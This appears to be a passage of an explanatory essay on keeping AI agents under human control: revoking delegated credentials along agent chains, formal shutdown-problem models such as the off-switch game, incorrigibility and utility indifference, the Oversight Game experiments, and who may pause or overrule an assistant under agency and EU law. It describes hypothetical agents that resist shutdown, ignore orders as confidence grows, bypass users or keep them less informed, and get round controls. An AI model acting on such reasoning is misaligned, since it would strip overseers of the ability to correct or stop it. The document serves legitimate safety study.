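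Counting actions can understate the harm. Yue's screenshot includes a command, labelled "nuclear option", to trash every inbox message older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. One command like this could remove thousands of messages, so a limit on an email agent should count messages rather than commands. Parakhin also warns that an agent under an attacker's control could use its remaining permitted actions on the most damaging ones available.

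### When agents delegate to other agents

A delegation chain forms when one agent passes part of its task and permissions to another, which may do the same. Suppose an assistant can read all of a household's email and spend up to 300 pounds a day. It gives an invoice-reading agent access to one folder, and that agent gives a translation agent a single letter from a foreign supplier. If the translation agent goes wrong, it can leak the letter but can't spend any money.

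Tomašev and colleagues propose a general rule that each agent passes on only the permissions a subtask requires. These permissions should specify operations as well as tools, for example by letting an agent read certain rows of a database but not change them. An agent may also need separate permission to pass anything on, because an agent that can do a task may not be good at judging other agents. If monitoring detects suspicious behaviour, the system should immediately cancel credentials along the whole chain of agents.

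Tomašev and colleagues propose this system but do not report building or timing it. Narrower permissions limit the harm a forgotten agent can do but don't stop the agent, so the cancellation still has to reach every agent further down the chain. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, called this problem "largely unsolved" when agents pass on permissions without contacting the original issuer. Checking each link would work, but the delay grows with the chain's length.

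Expiry dates help if they apply to the whole chain of credentials. The IETF's *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol* (2026), a draft and not an adopted standard, requires each credential to expire no later than the one it came from. Without this rule, an agent whose credential had one minute left could give another agent a new one valid for an hour.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a working system that can withdraw authority from a chain of agents within seconds. The parent agent regularly issues a signed, time-stamped message called a heartbeat. Agents below it must attach a recent heartbeat whenever they use a service. The service checks the signature and the time without contacting any other party. To cut off the whole chain, the operator stops the parent's heartbeats.

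With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, agents lose access within 40 seconds in the worst case, compared with 3,600 seconds for an ordinary one-hour credential. At 30 actions a minute, an agent can take at most 20 actions before losing access, instead of 1,800. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, all lost access within the predicted time. The system increased tool-use time by 0.71% for agents built on GPT-4o-mini.

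This design avoids the failure that Liu and colleagues demonstrated, because a lost message reduces access. However, the agents cannot distinguish a network fault from a withdrawal, so they may stop in the middle of legitimate work. The design also offers little protection if an attacker steals the parent's signing key and can produce new heartbeats. Deochake recommends keeping that key in secure hardware.

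### Agents with more than one authoriser

Cancelling everything below an agent can go too far. Suppose the household's assistant and its accountant's agent both use the same filing agent. If the household dismisses the assistant, the filing agent should still be able to work for the accountant. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose their authority when a user withdraws one delegation:

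T = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here G is the network of delegations, e is the delegation that the user withdraws, and reach(G) is the set of agents that can trace their authority back to a trusted source. The backslash means "without". T is the set of agents that lose their authority because they can't trace it back without e. The filing agent keeps its authority because it can also trace it through the accountant.

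The opposite error occurs when a chain crosses into another organisation. If the household's software can detect only the household's own agents, it may cancel the invoice reader but miss the translation agent that another company runs. Errors can also arise when a user withdraws two delegations at once. If the household dismisses both the assistant and the accountant's agent, and the software processes each dismissal separately, it will leave the filing agent running because each time the other authoriser still appears to be in place. The software has to remove both delegations before it works out which agents have lost authority.

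The VERA formula identifies who should lose authority, but it doesn't notify them or specify what a shared agent may continue to do. Zhu and Wang argue that the filing agent should not finish the assistant's tasks simply because the accountant still employs it. Each task needs fresh approval under the accountant's authority alone, or it must stop. A household that suspects fraud might reasonably cut off the filing agent and restore it later, since a day without filing does less harm than another forged payment.

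Software should keep the record of who has authority, because language models can lose track of it. *ResidualAuth* (2026) tested whether models could tell who was still authorised after a series of grants and withdrawals. When withdrawing one permission also ended another that depended on it, Qwen3.6 answered 19 of 32 pairs of questions correctly using its own running notes, and 30 using the full history. If Yue's explanation is right, her agent had a similar problem, because its shortened record no longer included the limit on its authority.

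## Why an AI system would accept being overruled

Controls that stop an agent from outside its software can have gaps, such as a tool that a developer forgot to connect or a service that still accepts an old credential. These gaps are more dangerous if the agent has a reason to look for them.

Almost any goal might give an AI system a reason to resist being switched off. An assistant that aims to get as many bills paid as possible, for example, will get fewer paid once the household switches it off, so it does better by that measure if it stays on. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that having one such goal doesn't mean an agent does better overall by staying on. The agent may have several goals, and if one of them is to respect the user's wishes, staying on against those wishes conflicts with that goal.

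Researchers have therefore looked for goals and beliefs that would give an agent no reason to resist being overruled. In their models, an agent "prefers" one option to another if it would choose it, whether or not it has feelings. The models show what an ideal decision-maker would do, while tests such as *ShutdownMod* (2026) measure whether actual AI systems comply with shutdown requests.

### The off-switch game

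*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is the standard model. An assistant considering an action moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the user to either allow it or switch the assistant off. The assistant's only aim is to do what is best for the user, but it is unsure what that is. Let U be the action's value to the user, which the user knows and the assistant doesn't.

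| The assistant's choice | Result if the user would allow the action | Result if the user would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |

A rational user allows the action when U is positive and switches the assistant off when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. For every possible value of U, the larger of U and 0 is at least U and at least 0, so the same is true on average:

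E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the larger of E[U], the value of acting, and 0, the value of switching off. So waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative, because waiting then keeps the gains and avoids the losses.

The proof works only because the user's choice depends on U, which gives the assistant a reason to accept the user's correction. If a random fault, such as a lightning strike, switched the assistant off half the time, waiting would be worth half of E[U]. That is never more than the better of the other two options, so the assistant would have no reason to accept correction from the fault.

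Suppose the assistant could move the household to a new energy tariff. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the change is worth 10 pounds to the user and a 0.4 probability that it costs them 10. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 pounds on average. Waiting for a rational user to decide is worth 6 pounds on average, because the user would reject the change if it would lose them money.

Now suppose the user errs at rate e, blocking some good changes and allowing some bad ones. Waiting is then worth

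0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. If the assistant is 95% confident, acting is worth 9 pounds and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e pounds, so waiting is better only if e is below 0.05.

| Assistant's confidence | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect user | Highest user error rate at which waiting is still better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 40% |
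| 0.80 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9.00 | 9.50 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.80 | 9.90 | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the result matches Mozannar and Sontag's rule for learning to defer. In this model, accepting oversight is therefore a case of deferring to whoever is more often right.

An assistant has less incentive to accept being overruled as it becomes more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. If it is 99% confident that a forged invoice is genuine, it has a reason to wait for the user's decision only if the user errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. Developers can't solve this by making the agent doubt everything, because it would then be useless. In the researchers' simulations, the agent was most valuable to its user when its uncertainty matched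 the evidence, and excess doubt did more damage when the agent had more actions to choose from.

The model also assumes that questions are free, so it leaves out the labour cost that the deferral threshold includes.

This matters less than it seems for the user's power to step in. The game treats acting without asking and disabling the off switch as the same move, but a household assistant can pay the electricity bill without asking and still leave the user able to cancel the payment. Leaving that control alone takes none of the user's time, so a small incentive to do so may be enough. However, the incentive becomes negative once the assistant rates its own judgement above the user's, and in the model the assistant then has a reason to get round the control as well as to stop asking.

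### Users who make mistakes

People don't make mistakes at the same rate in every decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a user who errs mostly when little is at stake, and who allows an action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more erratic user. If β is 5 pounds, the user allows an action worth 1 pound 55% of the time, one worth 10 pounds 88% of the time, and one worth 50 pounds almost always. If the assistant's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

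σ² × (average responsiveness of the user) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

Responsiveness is how much the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. The first term is large when the assistant is unsure and the user's decisions track what is good for them. The second term is what the assistant would expect to lose if corrections came at random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little doubt about what to do. If the toddler presses a red button, that gives the car almost no information, so the car should not offer the button.

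Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, remove the assumptions about bell curves and patterns of error. They show that the best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, its average gain G if it is good, its average loss L if it is bad, the probability r that the user allows a good action, and the probability s that the user stops a bad one. Waiting beats acting when

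(1 − p) × s × L > p × (1 − r) × G

The left side is the loss the user prevents on average, and the right side is the gain the user blocks. For waiting to beat switching off as well, the gain from the good actions the user allows must exceed the loss from the bad ones.

Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that a payment is correct. The payment would save the user 10 pounds if it is correct and cost 50 if it is wrong. The user catches 30% of wrong payments and rejects 2% of correct ones. Asking the user therefore prevents an average loss of 75 pence and blocks an average gain of 19 pence, so the assistant should ask first if asking has no drawbacks of its own. If a more nervous user catches the same 30% but rejects 10% of correct payments, the blocked gain rises to 95 pence and the assistant should act alone.

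### Obedience as the assistant learns

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but a household assistant sees its user make many. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a user who gives a series of orders and an assistant that decides whether to follow each one. The best possible assistant follows every order only if the user is perfectly rational. With any other user, it does better by inferring what the user wants from past orders and acting on that. In the long run, it follows only the orders it estimates are best.

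By this reasoning, an assistant's deference is temporary. After watching a household pay its bills for five years, the assistant would treat an unusual order as probably a mistake. It has more to gain from disobeying an erratic user than a careful one, although it also takes longer to learn from an erratic user's orders.

The result depends on the assistant's model including everything the user cares about. Suppose a user renews with a more expensive home insurer because it once handled a claim well. If the assistant's model covers only price and coverage limits, the renewal looks like a mistake to the assistant. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, an assistant whose model left out relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features made the assistant obey more. They conclude that developers should err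 towards including more features in the model and towards obedience.

They also propose a trial period. During the trial, the assistant follows every order and checks how often its model would have led it to obey an order if that order had been the first it received. With the estimation method they recommend, an assistant with a sound model should nearly always obey a first order. If the rate is low, the model is probably missing something, and the assistant keeps obeying after the trial. With a trial of ten orders, this assistant did better than one without a trial when features were missing from the model, and no worse when none were.

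The trial catches only the faults that make a user's orders look strange. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one because its software records both as the same one. The system predicts the user's choices perfectly, passes the trial, and then always performs the bad action. If the good action was to shut down, the system will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

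### Errors in the goal itself

Carey's main objection is that an assistant may be uncertain about the wrong thing. In one example, a system chooses between a safe option worth 1 to the user and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the user knows which. The system has these odds and treats the user's orders as evidence, as in the off-switch game. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the system assign a value of +54 to the −50 outcome.

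A faulty system prefers the risky option in both cases, so nothing the user says can change its choice. The user loses 50 in 5% of runs (10% × 50%), an average loss of 2.5 per run. The user can't gain more than 2 in any run, so they lose on average whatever orders they give. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty system also prefers carrying on to shutting down.

If developers instead hard-code the system to obey shutdown orders, the user can ask for the safe option and order a shutdown if the system does something else. The user then gets 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The loss returns if the system can avoid situations where the shutdown order works.

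The theorem in the off-switch game is correct, as Carey accepts, but it assumes that the agent's beliefs and goals contain no such error. A stop button is meant for occasions when something else has already gone wrong. Carey therefore argues for a small, simple shutdown module that developers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. The enforced stops at a bank or a gateway follow similar reasoning. *Human Control* (2023) makes fewer assumptions about people. It defines the shutdown problem so that the human can follow any policy, rational or not, and the problem counts as solved only if the human's expected utility is not negative.

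### Information the user doesn't have

Even a rational user and a well-built assistant with the same goal may do better if the assistant sometimes acts alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a user who wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

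| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so the user agrees. The average payoff over both versions is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. Running legacy code at once is worth 1 on average. When the assistant waits, the user can infer that the code is modern and allow it only on version 2.0, which makes modern code worth 2.5 on average. The overall average is 1.75. Under the best plan, the assistant therefore bypasses the user half of the time, even though the user makes no mistakes.

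Always deferring remains among the best policies if the user knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. In the file example, the assistant needs to send only one message, saying which type of code it has, and then wait. The user then runs the code only when it matches the computer, and the average rises to 2.

Partially improving the user's information can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with three operating systems, the assistant always waits for the user's decision when the user knows only the first digit of the version number. When the user knows the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to wait for a decision on one type of code and run the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the user decides less often. Garber and colleagues prove that a limited increase in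 what the assistant can say to the user can also reduce how often it defers.

If a user draws no conclusions from the fact that the assistant has asked, giving that user more information can lower the payoff, so the assistant may have an incentive to keep the user less informed. A household should therefore be able to see the invoice and the bank's records directly, not only the assistant's summary. The user still has to read them, however, and these results assume that reading and answering take no time or effort.

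### Making the agent neutral about shutdown

Wängberg and colleagues list several proposals that don't require the agent to be unsure of what the user wants, including agents that cannot learn that shutdown is possible and agents that prefer to be shut down. It would be hard to keep an assistant that reads its user's email from learning that it can be shut down, and an assistant that prefers shutdown would switch itself off instead of doing tasks such as paying bills.

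Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, compensates the agent for being shut down. Suppose an assistant expects to score 30 points by paying the rest of the month's bills. If the household stops it, it still receives 30 points, so it gains nothing by resisting or provoking a shutdown.

Carey shows that a simple version of this is brittle, because the system's safety depends on a trivial difference that nobody designed. If the compensation applies only once the agent has reached a point where the user can stop it, the agent will compare reaching that point with avoiding it and choose whichever serves its objective better. Even a slight advantage, such as being able to use the button's computing resources for something else, is enough to make the agent avoid the button.

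If developers continually adjusted the compensation to keep the agent exactly indifferent, its goals would not determine what it does. If the user's instruction broke every tie, the agent would have to defer whenever shutdown was possible, and a household that had delegated its bills to the agent would have to handle them itself again.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general result, which Thorstad sets out. Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make somebody less likely to press it, or make them more likely to. He assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself. Such an agent will try to stop people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody does, and will try to get them to press it if it prefers what it expects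 to happen when somebody does. A useful assistant usually prefers finishing its work to leaving it unfinished, so it seems bound to interfere with the button.

Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. The agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. If it runs until Thursday either way, it prefers to pay more bills correctly. It has no preference between running until Thursday and running until Friday.

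A gap in an agent's preferences differs from indifference in how the agent responds to a small bonus. Somebody who is indifferent between two identical hotel rooms will take whichever is a pound cheaper. But an extra pound from the law firm won't settle the choice for somebody who can't rank a career in law against one in music. Similarly, an agent with a gap in its preferences need not avoid the stop button just to save a little computing time.

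The technical difficulty is a large loss of performance, which Thorstad calls a high safety tax. Developers can ask such an agent to do well in the time it has, but they can't rely on it to value having more time. If a power cut is coming, the assistant has no reason to make the effort of moving to another computer, even though the user would want the Friday bills paid.

Thorstad also questions whether agents need such unusual preferences. A dog with something unpleasant in its mouth would rather eat it, but drops it when its owner asks. An assistant could similarly prefer to carry on if nobody has told it to stop, and to stop if somebody has. It could also value not tampering with the button, which Thornley's theorem rules out by assumption. Conditional preferences leave a gap, because the dog may go where it can't hear its owner before eating, and an assistant would likewise need a reason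 not to prevent the instruction from reaching it.

### Combining uncertainty with incomplete preferences

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that neither approach is enough by itself. They criticise Wängberg and colleagues for treating a mistaken user as one who tries to get the worst outcome, and for leaving out how the assistant learns what the user wants. In their version, the user is rational within limits, and the assistant learns the user's preferences from the user's choices. They prove that an assistant with such a user will stay under supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about those preferences, which a system that produces a single best guess does not do.

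Their argument for incomplete preferences is about the user's preferences, whereas Thornley's is about the agent's. Suppose a user can't rank mending the roof against visiting a brother abroad. If the assistant requires a choice, the user may choose the roof on Monday and the visit on Tuesday. The assistant then mistakes this inconsistency for error, and in the off-switch game a higher error rate is a reason to defer less. An assistant that accepts "I can't compare these" as an answer avoids that mistake. The same problem affects the training of language models, because developers usually ask people to pick the better of two answers without letting them say that neither is better.

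For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues give the user's instruction strict priority over the task. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers the task only to choose between options that comply equally. No number of paid bills can make up for ignoring an instruction to stop. Whether shutdown is good depends on what the user has said, so the agent has no standing preference for being on or off. It resembles Thorstad's dog, except that the owner's command always takes priority.

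They concede that an agent would find this priority hard to learn from examples of people's choices. Strict priority also causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. A plan with even a one-in-a-million lower chance of missing a stop message beats every other plan, however badly it does the job. An assistant that followed the rule literally might spend the day checking for messages. In practice, developers would have to decide which risks are small enough to ignore, which brings back part of the trade-off that strict priority was meant to remove.

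### The Oversight Game

The models so far mostly start from what an agent believes or values. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead leaves a finished agent unchanged and adds a layer that learns when to consult a person. At each step, the layer chooses to "play" (go ahead with the agent's proposed action) or "ask". At the same time, the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
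|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The human cannot intervene when the agent plays. A user who is watching closely and sees the assistant about to pay a fraudster cannot stop the payment, despite the effort of overseeing. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would lead an agent to defer voluntarily where forced intervention is impractical or impossible. Their results therefore cover only deferral, not a user's ability to withdraw authority.

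The first theorem needs two conditions. One is that the interaction is a "Markov potential game". In such a game, each side's expected value is the sum of a shared quantity Φ and a private term that the side's own choices cannot affect:

value to the agent = Φ + (a term set by the human's policy)

value to the human = Φ + (a term set by the agent's policy)

The other condition, the "ask-burden" assumption, is that the human's private term never falls when the agent switches from asking to playing. This means the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

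Under these conditions, if the agent does at least as well by playing instead of asking at some point, the human is no worse off. Switching from asking to playing cannot change the agent's private term, so any gain to the agent is a gain in Φ. The human receives the same gain in Φ, and the human's private term either stays the same or increases. For example, if the agent gains 3 and the human saves 1 by not being interrupted, the human gains 4.

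The ask-burden assumption excludes users who want to make the decisions themselves. If a user values approving every message to an estranged brother at 5, the same switch changes their total by 3 − 5 = −2, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies to them.

Developers can satisfy both conditions by giving the agent and the human identical rewards. Whatever raises the agent's value then raises the human's by definition, so the theorem adds little, and the hard part is making the rewards identical. In Carey's sign error, they differ. Overman and Bayati also prove a version for rewards that differ slightly. If each side's reward departs from a common one by at most κ per step, and the value of each later step shrinks by a factor γ, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 40, close to the penalty of 50 for a safety violation in their first experiment.

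Another way to meet the ask-burden assumption is to let the human intervene only by shutting the agent down. This requires the human to value the outcome of the proposed action at least as highly as the agent does. A payment to a fraudster does not meet this requirement, because the agent values it highly and the human does not.

The second theorem assumes that both sides receive identical rewards, with a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If the two sides can avoid unsafe actions altogether, there is a way to do so with the least possible oversight. Under that arrangement, neither side can reduce the total penalty for asking and overseeing by changing only its own behaviour without making the system unsafe. The theorem shows that such an arrangement exists, but the two sides still have to find it.

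In their first experiment, Overman and Bayati took an agent that had learned an efficient route across a grid of 10 by 12 squares and put lava in three places on the route. When the agent asked and the human oversaw, the system made a random move that avoided the lava, so the "human" could recognise danger but did not know where the goal was. At first, about 15% of moves or runs led to a violation. After 2,500 rounds of training there were none, and the agent still reached its goal. Both sides intervened about half of the time at the start and 28.2% of the time by the end.

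The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email, smart locks and payment services. In one, the user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but doesn't say what to buy or how much. The researchers trained two language models with 30 billion parameters, one to play the assistant and one to play the user. They used 114 of the scenarios for training and the other 30 for testing. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

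| | Agent asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

Individual runs varied around these averages, and in one the agent asked at 19.3% of safe steps. Even so, the two models learned to concentrate oversight where it was useful, without communicating directly.

The results are less reassuring for a household. The overseer was a language model trained on the same reward as the agent, and unlike a person, it was always alert and available. The researchers also labelled the risky steps when they built the scenarios, so they did not test risks that look routine, such as a forged invoice. Both experiments used simulated mistakes for training, but an assistant that learned this way with a real bank account would have to lose some money first.

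The agent also failed to ask at 0.6% of risky steps. Under the game's rules, those actions go ahead even if the human has chosen to oversee.

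## Who may overrule the system

The off-switch game and the Oversight Game each have a single human in charge. In practice, several people may have a claim to control the same AI system, and they may disagree. If an assistant pays an elderly father's bills, for example, his daughter may want to stop a payment he wants to make, and the company that runs the assistant can switch it off for both of them.

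The table gives a reasonable starting point for who should be able to pause the system, overrule one decision or revoke its authority altogether.

| Who | Pause | Overrule one decision | Revoke altogether |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The organisation that deploys the system | Yes | Yes, usually through its staff | Yes, for its own use |
| The developer | Yes, for all users at once | No, except by blocking a type of action | Yes, by ending the service |
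| A person the user has named | Yes, for a limited time | Only to block an action | Only if the user has agreed to it |
| A professional reviewer | Only the case under review | Yes | No |
| A regulator | Yes, by order | Rarely | Yes, by taking the system off the market |
| Somebody affected by a decision | No | Can ask for a review | No |

The powers to overrule an AI system differ because their holders know different things and could do different amounts of harm. A developer may be the first to discover a fault that affects every user, but it doesn't know whether a particular household owes the plumber 240 pounds. A bookkeeper can tell that an invoice is wrong, but shouldn't decide whether the household keeps its assistant. People affected by a decision need some remedy, but if they could all stop the system, a customer who owed a small firm money could switch off the agent that sends the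 payment reminders.

Someone named to oversee an AI assistant's payments is most useful with the power to pause them, because a mistaken pause is easy to undo. If a father let his daughter approve payments in his place, she could spend his money. She also has to see a payment to judge it, so he loses some privacy. He could limit this by having the assistant notify her only of payments above 500 pounds to new accounts, so that she doesn't learn about every visit to a clinic.

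### When the holders disagree

Suppose the assistant is about to send 3,000 pounds to a new account. The daughter pauses the payment, but the father wants it to go ahead. If he can resume it at once, her pause stops only the payments he hadn't noticed, and a fraudster on the phone can talk him through resuming it. If he can never resume it without her agreement, she controls his money.

A pause that expires after a day is a sensible compromise. If one in ten of the payments she pauses is fraudulent, and a day's delay lets the father see through half of those frauds, each pause saves 150 pounds on average (10% × 50% × 3,000), while a late bill costs about a pound a day. She should be able to pause each payment only once, because otherwise she could block it for good by pausing it again every day. This assumes the father can still manage his own affairs. If she doubts that, she needs a doctor's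 opinion and perhaps a court's, and should not be able to settle the matter by changing a setting in an app.

At work, the employer usually has the stronger claim, because the agent spends the employer's money and acts in its name. A company can withdraw a purchasing agent that one of its buyers wants to keep, or restart it after she has paused it. But if the company restarts the agent against her advice, it should not hold her responsible for the orders that follow. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a human overseer can become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure while the faulty machine stays in use. The failures of oversight they list include overseers who lack the power or the courage to intervene. A recruiter may be allowed to reject an AI system's ranking of candidates but seldom do so if her manager counts each rejection against her.

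The employer's authority does not extend to the employee's private accounts. If she has let the company's agent read her personal calendar, she should be able to end that access without anyone's permission.

The system can't distinguish the user from a thief who has stolen the user's login. If the user outranks everyone else, so does the thief, who can resume a payment that the user's daughter has paused and then remove her from the list of people with power over the assistant. Requiring stronger proof of identity to restore authority makes this harder. The system can also delay any removal from the list by a few days and notify everyone on it. A user who wants to remove a hostile former partner would not welcome that delay, so the system could stop showing the former partner any payments immediately and leave them only the power to pause until the delay ends.

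Users can also disagree with their own earlier instructions. A man who gambles might tell his assistant to refuse transfers to betting sites for six months, then ask it in the second month to lift the ban. Such commitments are often called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. Keeping the ban does little harm, since it restricts only the assistant and he can still make the transfer himself at the bank. Waiting a week before lifting the ban would respect both instructions.

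The opposite commitment is more dangerous. If he had told the assistant to invest 500 pounds a month and ignore any order to stop, he could not have corrected a mistake in the plan. Users should be able to bind themselves to giving an AI system less authority, but not to giving it authority they can't withdraw.

### Rules for pausing and resuming

A household or company can settle many of these conflicts in advance with a general rule, but people can abuse any of the obvious rules.

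| Rule | What it protects against | How somebody could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The latest instruction wins | A user who can't get control back | A thief only has to give the last order |
| Anyone may pause, only the user may resume | Mistakes the user hasn't noticed | A hostile relative pauses the assistant every evening until the home insurance lapses, or a fraudster persuades the user to resume |
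| Anyone may pause, two people must agree to resume | A stolen account, or a user whom a fraudster has deceived | One person refuses to agree until the other gives way on something else |
| Two people must approve every large payment | The same | A relative who set up both phones approves twice |

Letting anyone pause makes a timely stop more likely, but it also increases false alarms. If three people have the power and each has an even chance of seeing a warning in time, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of them will, compared with 50% for the user alone. If each of the three wrongly pauses 2% of good payments, about 6% get held up. The household can limit the disruption a hostile relative can cause by making pauses expire and capping how many each person may make in a month. It also needs a plan for when the user is in hospital and can't resume anything, such as letting the daughter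 resume regular bills but not payments to new accounts.

Two-person approval catches more mistakes if the two people judge separately. If each independently catches 80% of wrong payments, together they catch 96%. If the second person approves whatever the first has approved, they still catch only 80%. Requiring two approvals also slows decisions. If each person independently has a 50% chance of answering on the same day, both answer that day only 25% of the time. That delay may be acceptable before a large payment, but nobody should need a second person's agreement to stop the assistant.

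Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a system to identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second person may not simply copy the first. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can lead to someone losing their liberty.

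A household could combine these rules according to the type of payment. Anyone on the list could pause any payment for a day, the user alone could resume payment of an ordinary bill, and a second person would have to agree to a large payment to a new account.

### What agency law offers

In American and English law, a person who authorizes someone to act for them can normally end that authority at any time, even after promising not to, though they may owe compensation for breaking the promise. The main exception is authority that secures a debt, such as a lender's power to sell property that the borrower has pledged. The general rule supports the view that the man with the investment plan should be able to stop it.

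The law also protects outsiders who deal with an agent. If a principal has led a supplier to believe that an agent may place orders, the supplier can usually hold the principal to those orders until it has reason to know that the agent's authority has ended. Lawyers call this apparent authority. Suppose a household's assistant has ordered materials from a builders' merchant for a year. The household dismisses the assistant on Monday, but one of its credentials still works, and on Tuesday it orders £900 of timber. The household may have to pay unless it has told the merchant about the dismissal. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has said or done, so an assistant can't create it by claiming to have permission.

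Courts developed these rules for human agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. On that view, the household is in much the same position as if it had sent the order itself. It is less settled how well this view fits software that chooses its own actions.

Under agency law, an ordinary grant of authority usually ends when the person who gave it loses the mental capacity to make decisions, which is when the father would most need his daughter's help. If he wants her to manage the assistant after that, he should give her a lasting power of attorney (a durable power of attorney in the United States), because naming her in an app is not enough.

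### Stopping a system and reviewing its decisions

A right to stop a system and a right to have its decision reviewed protect different people. A bank clerk who halts a faulty credit-scoring system protects the next applicants, but the applicant it rejected yesterday still has no loan. If that applicant appeals and wins, the system keeps scoring everyone else. If it wrongly rejects 50 in every 1,000 applicants and five of them appeal successfully, the other 45 remain rejected.

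EU law gives the power to stop an AI system mainly to organisations and their staff. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems with an override and a stop button. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that punishes a recruiter for using the override has arguably not given her that authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

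Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both of them:

- They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
- They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices and lifts.

These dates don't depend on whether technical standards are ready, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so companies should not count on another delay. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender could therefore keep using an old scoring system for years without having to comply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even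 if the design hasn't changed.

A household's bill-paying assistant probably falls outside both articles. The high-risk examples in the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, include sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, but nothing like paying one's own bills. The Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, also excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Such a household has to rely on its bank and whatever controls the developer provides.

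Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

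*When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) explains that a decision still counts as solely automated under Article 22 if the people involved can't influence how the automated result leads to the final decision. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee click "approve". An employee who can influence the decision may still fail to review the case carefully, but that is a separate problem.

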